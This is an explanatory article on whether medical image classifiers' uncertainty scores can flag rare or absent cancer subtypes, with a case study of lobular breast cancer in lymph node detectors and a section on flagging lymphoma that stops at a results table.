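# Rare cancer subtypes missing from training data: can a classifier's uncertainty flag them?

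## Why classifiers fail on rare cancers, and what "uncertainty" measures

A medical image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of diagnoses. Today it is nearly always a neural network. In cancer care, the image may be a photograph of a skin lesion, a brain scan or a whole-slide image, a digital scan of a full slide of stained tissue. A whole-slide image is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small square patches and combines the results. Developers train these classifiers on images that doctors have already diagnosed, which include thousands of images of common cancers but only a handful, or none, of many rare ones.

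A classifier with this gap could still be safe to use if it flagged the cases it was likely to misread, so that a doctor could take them over. Flagging, also called abstention, is usually based on some measure of the classifier's uncertainty. The worrying cases are unflagged errors, which are wrong predictions that the system presents as reliable.

### The long tail of cancer diagnoses

Pathologists distinguish hundreds of cancers, and a small number of them account for most patients. The others are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of cases. The cutoff for "rare" is a convention that varies. European registries count a cancer as rare below 6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, while the US National Cancer Institute's *rare cancer* dictionary entry sets the limit at 15. The United Kingdom's *Rare Cancers Act 2026* covers any cancer that affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people.

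In *Proposal for a New Classification of Rare Cancers*, Rikitake, Yatabe and colleagues (2025) applied the European threshold to 4.1 million cancers diagnosed between 2016 and 2019 in Japan, where the law requires hospitals to report every cancer. Rare cancers made up 20.0% of these cases, spread over 395 entities, while 19 common entities made up 78.8%. On average, a common entity therefore had about 42,000 new patients a year and a rare one about 520.

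Other registries give similar figures. *The burden of rare cancers among adults in the Canton of Geneva* (Bot, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 13.75%, somewhat below the 15% to 24% in recent national studies, most of which also counted children. *What are rare cancers?*, a page by the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), gives about 24% for the European Union and the United Kingdom. In Geneva, 58.4% of patients with a rare cancer survived five years, compared with 62.3% of those with a common one. After adjustment for age and sex, the risk of death was 40% higher for patients with rare cancers.

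Of the 395 rare entities in the Japanese list, 364 occur in organs where cancer is common. Breast cancer, for example, is among the most common cancers, but metaplastic breast carcinoma is rare. In Japan, only about 416 women a year are diagnosed with it, 114 men with neuroendocrine carcinoma of the prostate, and fewer than ten people with pulmonary blastoma, a lung tumour. A developer who collects "lung cancer" slides from one or two hospitals may well never see a pulmonary blastoma.

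Rarity also varies by place. *Incidence and survival of rare cancers in the US and Europe* (Botta, Gatta and colleagues, 2020) compared registry data from 2000 to 2007 and found that the incidence of invasive lobular carcinoma of the breast was above the European threshold for rare cancers in Europe but below it in the United States. For a classifier, the relevant number is how many examples its training set contains, and national incidence is only a rough guide to that.

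### Why training favours the common classes

A neural network first converts an image into a list of numbers, its features $h$. The last layer holds one list of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, and multiplies it with the features to give a raw score $z_k = w_k \cdot h$. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into the numbers that users see:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These softmax scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. For each training image, the loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the score of the correct class $y$. The loss is close to 0 when that score is near 1, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the average loss over all the images.

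The average loss weights each class by its number of images. Suppose 1 training image in 1,000 shows a particular rare cancer, and the network gives the correct label a score of only 0.007 on each of them, a loss of about 5. Together these images add 0.005 to the average. Reducing the loss on every other image by 0.01 lowers the average by about 0.01, twice as much as reducing the loss on the rare images to zero. A network that never outputs the rare class can still be right 99.9% of the time.

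A large network can often fit both, so the arithmetic alone does not explain the failure. The individual training steps add to the problem. *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning* (2022) splits the update of a class's weights into an attraction towards the features of its own images and a repulsion from the features of all other images. For a rare class, the repulsion dominates because the other images far outnumber its own. The common classes repel two rare classes in nearly the same way, so the rare classes' weights drift towards each other.

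Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, worked out where this drift ends by analysing a simplified network in which only the last layer and the features can vary. Once the ratio of images per common class to images per rare class passes a finite threshold, the weights of all the rare classes become identical. The rare classes then get identical scores on every image, so the network cannot tell them apart. The researchers also saw this "Minority Collapse" close to the predicted threshold in a real image network. That network was trained on everyday photographs, with seven classes of 5,000 images each and three smaller classes. Even below the threshold, the rare classes lay closer together than the common ones.

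Whether full collapse occurs depends on how the network is trained. According to *Imbalance Trouble* (2022), if the regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small) is weak enough, full collapse does not occur and the network separates its training images perfectly. But a network that separates its twelve training images of a rare tumour from the other classes may still misclassify a new one, because twelve images cover little of the variety in how the tumour can look.

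Recent public benchmarks for long-tailed medical images use chest X-rays, so their evidence on cancer is indirect. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) grouped diseases by frequency, from above 10% of images to below 0.1%. Performance fell steadily as diseases became rarer, and all teams had a substantial gap between common and rare diseases. *TRCGL-Net* (2026) reports that two widely used networks dropped to a mean average precision of about 0.01 on the rarest classes. This metric is higher when a classifier ranks images that show a disease above those that don't. Part of such a drop comes from the metric itself, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of images that show the disease, which is tiny for rare diseases.

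Developers can correct for imbalance by making rare images count for more in training. Sulake (2026), in *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, compared several loss functions on about 143,000 X-rays with 30 disease labels. A loss that uses a wider margin for rare classes, and gives their images extra weight late in training, consistently performed better than the standard loss on those classes. But reweighting adds no new examples, so it cannot help when a class has no images at all.

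### Scarce, absent and hidden subtypes

A rare cancer is a scarce subtype if it has its own label but only a few training images. The classifier can choose the correct label, so a mistake is an ordinary misclassification, and a useful uncertainty score would be high on the misclassified images.

An absent subtype has no training images and usually no label. If the classifier must choose between two named tumours and the patient has another one, both choices are wrong, and the only good outcome is a flag. Researchers call a case "out-of-distribution" if it is of a kind that the training data did not cover. Such a case is "near" if it resembles the training classes and "far" if it does not. For a classifier trained on carcinomas, a sarcoma may be far, while an unusual carcinoma may be very near. A detector that only separates "cancer" from "healthy" can still classify an absent subtype correctly,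 because the "cancer" label is broad enough to include it.

The remaining possibility is that the training set contains examples of the rare subtype, but under a shared label such as "cancer", and nobody has counted them. A classifier can then perform poorly on the subtype while a good average for the whole class conceals the failure. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. For example, if a detector finds 98% of the types that make up 98% of cancers, but only half of the type that makes up the other 2%, its overall sensitivity (the share of true cases found) is still 97%.

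Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist add finer labels to existing X-ray test sets. A hip fracture detector caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total, and 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6%. Their most worrying case was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They measured performance on it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain (the usual treatment) and 0.77 for those without one. About 80% of the positive cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose condition a doctor had already found.

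Rarity only partly explained the failures. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, images with metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases and were the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% but reached only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and its training labels were also poor. This suggests that a rare cancer's appearance matters as well as its frequency, so a conspicuous rare tumour may be easier to detect than a more common one that looks like healthy tissue.

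Finding a weak subgroup normally requires someone to have recorded which patients belong to it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore advises developers to mark relevant subsets within their test data. Records often lack the detail for this, so Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried an automatic search in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They grouped images by visual features and by the classifier's own outputs, without using diagnoses or patient data, and then measured accuracy within each group. For a classifier that sorted skin lesions into malignant and benign, the search found a group of 738 lesions with an accuracy of 5%. Only 17 of them were malignant, so at least 680 of the errors were benign lesions that the classifier called malignant. The method can find a group of similar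 images that the classifier often gets wrong, but someone still has to look at the images to learn what they have in common.

### Softmax scores and calibration

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the highest softmax score. It needs no extra computation, but it has a built-in weakness with subtypes missing from the training data. Suppose a skin classifier has three classes, melanoma, mole and basal cell carcinoma, and receives an image of Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer. The three softmax scores must still sum to 1, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

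Softmax scores also depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give the first class a softmax score of 0.99. Raw scores of −2, −7 and −8 give the same 0.99, although the evidence for every class is much weaker. Unusually strong features can raise the softmax score further. Doubling 6, 1 and 0 to 12, 2 and 0 gives 0.99995. An unknown tumour may fall between the known classes and receive an even spread of scores, so that its highest score is low enough to flag it. But it may equally fall well inside the region of one known class. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024) describes the practical result in pathology, where existing classifiers tend to misread or miss uncommon diagnoses.

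Calibration is the property that scores match frequencies. Among all the predictions that a well-calibrated classifier makes with a score of 0.9, about 90% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ by score and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of correct predictions in a group and conf is its mean score. This measure is also an average over patients, and hidden stratification affects it in the same way. For example, suppose 1,000 predictions have a score of 0.95, with 980 for common cancers and 20 for a rare subtype. If 946 of the common-cancer predictions and 4 of the rare-subtype predictions are correct, the total is 950, so calibration is perfect. Yet a patient with the rare subtype faces an 80% chance of error despite the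 score of 0.95. Good calibration also does not guarantee useful flags. A classifier that gave every patient the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not show which predictions were more likely to be wrong.

### Estimating what the network does not know

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty, which *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes for medical images. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from blur or noise in the image, or from a lesion on which experts would disagree, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Unfamiliarity with a rare cancer is epistemic, so a score that isolated epistemic uncertainty would be the natural basis for a flag.

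A single forward pass through one network cannot show how much the prediction depends on gaps in the training data. The common remedy is to produce several predictions for the same image and examine how they vary.

- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, each from a different random start. Where training images are plentiful the networks tend to end up with similar outputs. Where there are none, little constrains them, and their outputs can diverge.
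- Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. If it stays on at the time of prediction, repeated passes over one image give slightly different answers. Zou and colleagues found it behind most of the work on medical image classification, and criticised it as inefficient because it needs many passes.
- Test-time augmentation keeps the network fixed and changes the image, for example by rotating it or shifting its colours. It measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes that should not matter. That often has more to do with the image than with missing training data.

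Suppose that any of these methods yields $M$ predictions, with $p_{m,k}$ the score of class $k$ in prediction $m$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average over the $M$ predictions. Two formulas then turn them into an uncertainty score. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged prediction spreads over the classes, and so captures total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

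Mutual information measures how much the individual predictions disagree, and serves as an estimate of the epistemic part:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The second term is the average entropy of the single predictions. Two networks and two classes are enough to show the difference:

| Scores from network 1 | Scores from network 2 | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
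|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |

When each network splits its probability evenly between the classes, entropy is high but there is no disagreement. When the networks confidently predict different classes, entropy is just as high, but nearly all of it comes from disagreement. When they confidently predict the same class, both entropy and disagreement are low. This happens with a clear case of a common cancer, but also with a rare tumour that both networks misclassify as a common one. Training the networks separately does not protect against this error, because they learn from the same images and so have the same gaps.

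Some methods do not rely on variation between predictions. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels, built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Anomaly detection learns what common findings look like and scores each new case by its distance from them.

### Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers test uncertainty scores in two ways and usually report an AUROC for both, which makes the results easy to confuse. In misprediction detection, the classifier's wrong answers are the positive cases and its right answers are the negatives. An AUROC of 0.9 means that when one wrong and one right answer are drawn at random, the wrong one has the higher uncertainty 90% of the time. In out-of-distribution detection, unfamiliar inputs are the positive cases and familiar inputs are the negatives, whether or not the classifier answered correctly.

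An uncertainty score can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other. If it is high on blurred and borderline images, where most errors on common cancers occur, but low on a tumour type absent from training that closely resembles a common one, it will detect mispredictions well on a test set of known classes but fail to detect unfamiliar tumours. A score based on distance from the training images can have the opposite profile, because a borderline case between two common classes resembles those images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that distance-based detectors catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how an image was taken, even when these degrade performance. This is only partial support because it concerns image quality rather than tumour type, but the mechanism is the same. With a broad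 label such as "cancer", the two tests can require opposite answers on the same image, because a classifier can correctly label an absent subtype as cancer even though the input is unfamiliar.

Even with a high AUROC, doctors can also face many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 cases are rare cancers, and a threshold flags 90% of them and 10% of the other cases, doctors will receive 90 rare cancers and 9,990 other cases, or 111 false alarms for each rare cancer caught. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more rare cancers.

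A high AUROC for misprediction detection does not guarantee that the uncertainty score catches errors on rare cancers, because it averages over all errors in the test set. If 980 of 1,000 errors involve common cancers, with an AUROC of 0.90, and 20 involve a rare subtype, with an AUROC of 0.30, the overall AUROC is 0.89. Yet an AUROC of 0.30 means that a misclassified rare cancer gets a lower uncertainty score than a correct prediction in 70% of pairs. Only a separate AUROC for the rare subtype would reveal this problem, and with 20 errors it would be imprecise.

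## Lobular breast cancer: a scarce subtype whose errors are hard to flag

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, reported a separate AUROC of this kind for lobular breast cancer. Their classifier was designed to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes in the armpit, which pathologists check to decide how advanced a cancer is and how to treat it. About 70% of breast cancers are ductal carcinomas, and roughly 10% are lobular carcinomas, the second most common type. Lobular carcinoma is far more common than most of the cancers on the registries' rare lists, but the researchers used it as a stand-in for any subtype with few training examples.

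### The experiment

The training images came from Camelyon16, a public collection of 399 lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. The researchers used 270 of these slides to train a deep ensemble of five copies of ResNet18, a small standard image network. Each network gives a patch a tumour score between 0 and 1, and the patch counts as tumour if its score is above a chosen cut-off.

The test slides came from a hospital in Sweden. Both test sets had the same 3,480 healthy patches. One also had 3,480 patches of lobular tumour from only 14 slides, and the other had 3,480 patches of ductal tumour from 39 slides.

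A single network detected ductal tumour with an AUROC of 0.982, slightly better than its 0.975 on Dutch test slides, so the change of hospital did little harm by itself. For lobular tumour the AUROC was 0.899. (The text of the paper gives 0.889, but two of its tables have 0.899.)

At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier missed between about 23% and 35% of the lobular tumour patches. It was right on 93.9% of the patches in the ductal set and 82.3% in the lobular set. Both sets contain the same healthy patches, and therefore the same false alarms, so the difference of about 807 patches must come from missed tumour. This gives the lower bound of 23%. The upper bound is 35% because the classifier made only about 1,232 errors in the lobular set, including false alarms.

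The next question was whether uncertainty could pick out these errors. The researchers averaged the tumour scores of the five networks and turned the average $\bar s$ into an uncertainty score:

$$u = 1 - 2(\bar s - 0.5)^2$$

This score is highest when the average is 0.5 and lowest when it is 0 or 1. The baseline applies the same formula to the softmax score of one network. The table shows the AUROC for detecting mispredictions at three cut-offs.

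| Cut-off for tumour | Subtype in test set | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, five networks | AUROC, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lobular | 85.4% | 0.593 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | Ductal | 95.4% | 0.784 | 0.766 |
| 0.5 | Lobular | 82.3% | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| 0.5 | Ductal | 93.9% | 0.842 | 0.829 |
| 0.9 | Lobular | 78.4% | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| 0.9 | Ductal | 91.0% | 0.903 | 0.896 |

Errors were much harder to detect in the lobular set at every cut-off. The ensemble helped little. At the 0.5 cut-off, it raised the lobular AUROC by 0.015 over the plain softmax score, but the gap between the two subtypes was 0.164. Test-time augmentation, with 50 altered copies of each patch, gave nearly the same result as the ensemble (0.669).

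The better lobular figure, 0.754, comes at a cut-off of 0.9, where the classifier is least accurate. This cut-off turns tumour patches with scores between 0.5 and 0.9 into errors. Many of these have middling scores and therefore high uncertainty, so they are easy to flag, but a lower cut-off would have avoided them. At a cut-off of 0.1, the classifier misses only the tumour patches that score below 0.1, and their uncertainty is low by construction. The same subtraction as before shows that they made up at least a fifth of all lobular tumour patches. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues describe lobular misprediction detection at the most accurate cut-off as "not much better than a random guess".

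The abstract is more optimistic, putting the share of mispredictions that uncertainty estimates detect at "between 70 and 90%". This range seems to come from the AUROCs on the other test sets, though a reader could easily assume it includes lobular cancer. The ensemble's averaged score had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.89 on the Dutch slides and 0.73 to 0.86 on the Swedish slides as a whole, while two of the three lobular values are below 0.70.

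The share of errors caught also depends on how many correct predictions the user is willing to flag, so the AUROC alone doesn't give it. Suppose the uncertainty scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of the correct predictions would then catch 55% of the errors at the ductal AUROC of 0.842, but only about 26% at the lobular AUROC of 0.678. For ductal cancer, flagging 40% of the correct predictions would catch 88% of the errors.

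### Five networks that agree on the wrong answer

Lobular cancer is hard to see in a lymph node because its cells typically lack E-cadherin, a protein that holds cells together, so they spread diffusely instead of forming a solid mass. *Risk Stratification and Surgical De-Escalation in T1 Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* explains that the cells also resemble lymphocytes, the immune cells that fill a healthy lymph node. Software can confuse the two even outside lymph nodes. The model in *ECTIL* (2025), which estimates how many lymphocytes have entered a breast tumour, counted tumour cells as lymphocytes in some lobular cancers. Its AUROC was 0.64 for lobular cancers and 0.73 for cancers "of no special type", the current name for ductal carcinoma.

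A network that mistakes lobular cells for lymphocytes will give the patch a low tumour score, and four more networks trained on the same slides may well do the same. The invented scores below, for two patches that both contain lobular tumour, show how this affects predictive entropy and mutual information, the two uncertainty formulas from the previous section.

| Tumour scores from five networks | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
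|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

At a cut-off of 0.5 the ensemble misses both patches, but an uncertainty flag would catch only the second, where the networks disagree. A patch of real lymphocytes could produce the same five scores as the first, in which case no formula using only these scores could tell the tumour from healthy tissue. An uncertainty threshold low enough to flag the first patch would also flag many healthy ones.

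Pocevičiūtė and colleagues did not publish the five networks' separate scores for each lobular patch, so the networks' confident agreement is an inference from two results. Many lobular tumour patches scored below 0.1, and averaging over the five networks hardly improved error detection. If the networks had often disagreed on the missed patches, averaging should have moved those patches' scores towards 0.5 and made them much easier to flag.

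The researchers tested only the averaged softmax score on lobular cancer, so it is unknown whether a direct measure of disagreement between the networks would have done better. Their results on the Swedish slides as a whole give little reason to expect so. At a cut-off of 0.5, the ensemble's mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.769, below the 0.779 of a single network's softmax score. Monte Carlo dropout reached at most 0.622.

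Predictive entropy needs no separate lobular test. With two classes, both entropy and the researchers' averaged-score formula depend only on how far the average score is from 0.5, so they rank patches in the same order and must have the same AUROC. The published values are identical on the Dutch slides, but on the Swedish slides they are 0.791 for the averaged score and 0.766 for entropy, a difference the formulas do not explain. The paper's conclusion that the averaged score performs better than entropy on slides from a new hospital therefore needs checking.

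The networks in a more varied ensemble might disagree more often. The five networks used the same architecture and training slides, and differed only in their random seeds. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues suggest bagging, in which each network trains on a different random sample of the data. But if lobular examples are scarce in the full training set, they will be scarce in every sample too.

### Scarce data or a difficult tumour?

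Pocevičiūtė and colleagues treat the lobular result as an effect of under-representation in the training data, but they did not vary or report the number of lobular training examples. Lobular cancer could also be harder to recognise no matter how many examples a network has seen.

Pathologists also find lobular cancer harder to detect. In *Clinical Applicability of the WHO Reporting System*, needle samples from armpit lymph nodes revealed 94 of 105 ductal metastases (89.5%) but only 9 of 14 lobular ones (64.3%). *Validity of Intraoperative Imprint Cytology and Frozen Section* reports a smaller gap for cells pressed from a lymph node onto a glass slide during surgery, with a sensitivity of 85.7% for lobular cancer and 90.7% for cancer of no special type. These pathologists examined loose cells rather than slices of tissue, and 14 cases are very few. Still, the results make it likely that part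 of the classifier's difficulty comes from how the tumour looks.

The evidence for scarcity comes from another study of the same Swedish archive, by a team that included three of the same researchers. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022) reported that about 12% of the slides in Camelyon16 were lobular, compared with about 33% in their own test sets. They tested a different network, which a pathology group at Radboud University Medical Center had trained on slides from five Dutch centres. Its AUROC for whole slides of Swedish sentinel nodes, the first nodes to which a tumour drains, was 0.929, rising to 0.992 when the lobular slides were excluded.

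They then retrained the network with Swedish slides added. The AUROC rose to 0.972 with lobular slides included and to 0.997 without them. The network had little room to improve on ductal cancer, so nearly all of the gain must have come from the lobular slides. This is weak evidence that the original network had seen too few of them, because the combined test sets had only 24 slides with metastases and the improvement on sentinel nodes was not statistically significant. Retraining also exposed the network to the Swedish hospital's stains and scanners, which may have helped it with lobular slides in particular.

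Both explanations are probably true, but they have different consequences. More examples can reduce errors caused by scarcity. If a lobular patch is truly indistinguishable from lymphocytes at the scan's resolution, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a well-trained network should give it a score near the actual share of tumour among such patches. The networks scored a fifth of the tumour patches below 0.1 in a test set where half of all patches were tumour, which suggests that they had not learned to do this. However, the Camelyon16 training slides may have contained so many lymphocytes for each lobular cell that a low score was a fair estimate there. The training procedure drew equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches but did not balance the subtypes.

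The experiment was also limited to patches, while a pathologist decides about a whole slide. Missing a third of the patches in a large metastasis may not matter if the classifier detects the rest. *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2023) tested whole slides, using ten classifiers trained on 770 Camelyon slides. Each classifier gives every patch an attention weight and combines the patches into one decision for the slide. The average AUROC was 0.92 on 207 slides from patients with ductal cancer and 0.85 on 68 slides from patients with lobular cancer. The gap between the subtypes therefore persists when classifiers use the whole slide.

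This follow-up tested whether a change in average uncertainty reveals that a classifier performs worse on a whole group of slides, such as those from lobular cancers. It did not test whether uncertainty identifies the individual slides that the classifier misreads. For each classifier, the researchers correlated the change in uncertainty with the measured drop in performance across the groups. The correlation was only 0.45 for the entropy of a deep ensemble. For the softmax score of a single classifier it was −0.29, so larger changes in uncertainty tended to accompany smaller drops in performance.

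A measure that ignores the classifier's scores did better. It takes the features of the 64 patches with the highest attention in each slide, averages them, and compares two groups of slides by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$ of these averages:

$$d = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance $d$ is zero when the two groups have the same mean and covariance, and it had a correlation of 0.70 with the drop in performance. A hospital that already knows which of its patients have lobular cancer could use $d$ to learn that a classifier may be unreliable for them as a group. However, $d$ does not indicate whether a difference helps or harms performance. For example, the ductal slides differed, but the classifiers did better on them than on the original Dutch test slides.

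### How flagging can leave the rare group behind

When a hospital adds flags to a classifier, average accuracy usually improves, which can hide how little the rare group gains. In an invented example, the classifier misreads 45 of 900 common cases and 20 of 100 rare cases. Flags catch 80% of the errors on common cases but only 30% of those on rare cases. For simplicity, the example has no flags on correct predictions.

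| | Common cases | Rare cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before flagging | 45 of 900 (5.0%) | 20 of 100 (20.0%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| Errors flagged | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Unflagged errors among remaining cases | 9 of 864 (1.0%) | 14 of 94 (14.9%) | 23 of 958 (2.4%) |

Accuracy on the unflagged cases is 97.6%, compared with 93.5% on all cases before flagging. Patients in the rare group also benefit, because six of their misclassified cases now go to a doctor. But they account for 61% of the unflagged errors, compared with 31% of all errors before flagging. An unflagged prediction is about 14 times as likely to be wrong for them as for a patient with a common cancer, up from four times before flagging. Doctors may also check unflagged cases less carefully, which would make the rare group's 14 remaining errors more dangerous than they were before.

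Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real classifiers. Selective classification means letting a classifier abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. The researchers used five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. In each dataset, a misleading cue makes one group hard to classify. The X-ray task was to find fluid around the lung, and the cue was a chest tube or similar device, much like the chest drain in the collapsed lung example of hidden stratification.

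As the classifiers abstained more often, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose steadily on only one, a text dataset, and more slowly than in the other groups. Abstaining on half of all cases in that dataset raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. On three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, a dataset of hair colour in photographs, it fell throughout, because the more confident the classifier was on this group, the more often it was wrong. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the plain softmax score.

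Jones and colleagues also worked out when abstaining helps a group. They define the margin of a prediction as its confidence if it is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold $\tau$, the classifier abstains on all margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(x)$ is the share of the group with a margin of at most $x$, the accuracy on the remaining cases is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

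The numerator counts confident correct predictions, and the denominator counts all confident predictions, right or wrong. The researchers proved that, for bell curves and other symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition on their shape, raising the threshold always improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and always reduces it if it starts below 50%.

For three groups whose margins follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold of one standard deviation has these effects:

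- A group with 95% accuracy rises to 99.5%, which removes nine-tenths of its error rate.
- A group with 70% accuracy rises to 83%, which removes less than half of it.
- A group with 40% accuracy falls to 32%.

Lobular tumour patches resemble the middle group. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier of Pocevičiūtė and colleagues recognised 65% to 77% of them and at least 88% of ductal tumour patches. If the margins were roughly bell-shaped, flagging would improve accuracy on the remaining predictions for both subtypes, but lobular cancer would fall further behind in relative terms. For a rare cancer that a classifier gets wrong more often than right, the theorem predicts that flagging lowers accuracy on the remaining cases.

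Jones and colleagues tested a way to make the groups more equal before adding any flags. They trained classifiers to reduce the loss of whichever group currently had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group at similar rates, although small gaps remained on two datasets, including the X-rays. The method requires a group label for every training image, which is feasible for lobular cancer because pathology records normally state the subtype of the primary tumour. Like reweighting, it cannot help with a subtype that is absent from the training data.

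### Tests with pathology foundation models

ResNet18 was already a small, old network in 2022. Pathology groups now usually start from a foundation model, a much larger network that has learned general features from millions of tissue images without a diagnosis for each. Better features might separate lobular cells from lymphocytes, and several foundation models with different training data might disagree on images where five copies of one network agree. Two studies from November 2026 test parts of this idea, but neither includes lobular cancer in lymph nodes.

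In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on top of four foundation models. The 547 breast slides fell into three broad groups, benign, malignant and atypical, the last being abnormal growths between the other two. Only 89 slides were atypical, so the training procedure drew each lesion type equally often to compensate. All four classifiers misread the same 40% of atypical slides, compared with 6% of benign slides and 12% of malignant ones. Predictive uncertainty did not single out the errors on atypical slides, and the researchers concluded that combining the four models was unlikely to help.

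Atypical growths are not a rare cancer, and they are hard to classify as well as scarce, so this comparison has the same weakness as the lobular one. Pathologists in an earlier study agreed with the reference diagnosis in only about half of atypical cases. The training labels make the class harder still, because each slide is labelled by its most severe lesion. Of the slides on which experts had marked atypical ductal hyperplasia, one of the two atypical types, only 39% had it as their label.

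The researchers also tested their classifiers on 118 slides from a Spanish hospital, where the classifiers confidently agreed on a benign label for one invasive carcinoma. This happened with all four foundation models and all three methods for combining the patches. A separate threshold, set low enough to catch at least 94% of atypical and malignant slides, flagged this carcinoma with three of the four models in most repetitions. But it also flagged 93% to 100% of the benign slides from that hospital, so the flag carried almost no information.

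Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had better results in *When Foundation Models Disagree*. They trained a separate classifier on each of five foundation models and combined the outputs into one confidence score. Half of the score reflects how concentrated the combined prediction for the slide is, and the other half reflects how much the predictions for different parts of the slide vary across models and regions, measured with the same formula as mutual information. On seven tasks, including subtypes of kidney cancer, sarcoma and brain tumours, this score separated right from wrong answers better than either the best single model or a simple average of all five.

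Disagreement between different foundation models is therefore more useful than disagreement within a single model, at least on average over a test set. Shen and colleagues report this result for whole tasks, so it is unclear whether it also holds for the rare subtypes within them. Their method is also weak when all five classifiers choose the same wrong label. It then keeps only the most confident of the five predictions, so the first half of the score rates the shared error as especially safe. Only variation between parts of the slide can then lower the confidence, and a lymph node in which every region looks like ordinary lymphocytes would show little variation.

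## Cancers absent from training in lymph node detectors

A breast cancer detector has a correct label for lobular tumours, though they are scarce in its training data, but it has no label for lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphocytes. A lymph node with lymphoma is neither "normal" nor a "breast metastasis", so the detector should flag it.

### Lymphoma in a detector built for breast cancer

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) tested whether uncertainty can flag a cancer missing from the training data. They trained networks to distinguish normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer metastases, then ran them on lymph nodes containing lymphoma. The AUROC is the chance that lymphoma gets a higher uncertainty score than familiar lymph node tissue. The table gives the results from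 their conference slides, with the reported ranges in brackets.

| Method | AUROC for lymphoma | Familiar tissue flagged at 95% detection of lymphoma |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.842 (0.775–0.913) | 45.2% (25.1–65.4%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.883 (0.815–0.941) | 48.3% (26.9–68.2%) |
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.868 (0.799–0.929) | 43.4% (24.0–62.5%) |
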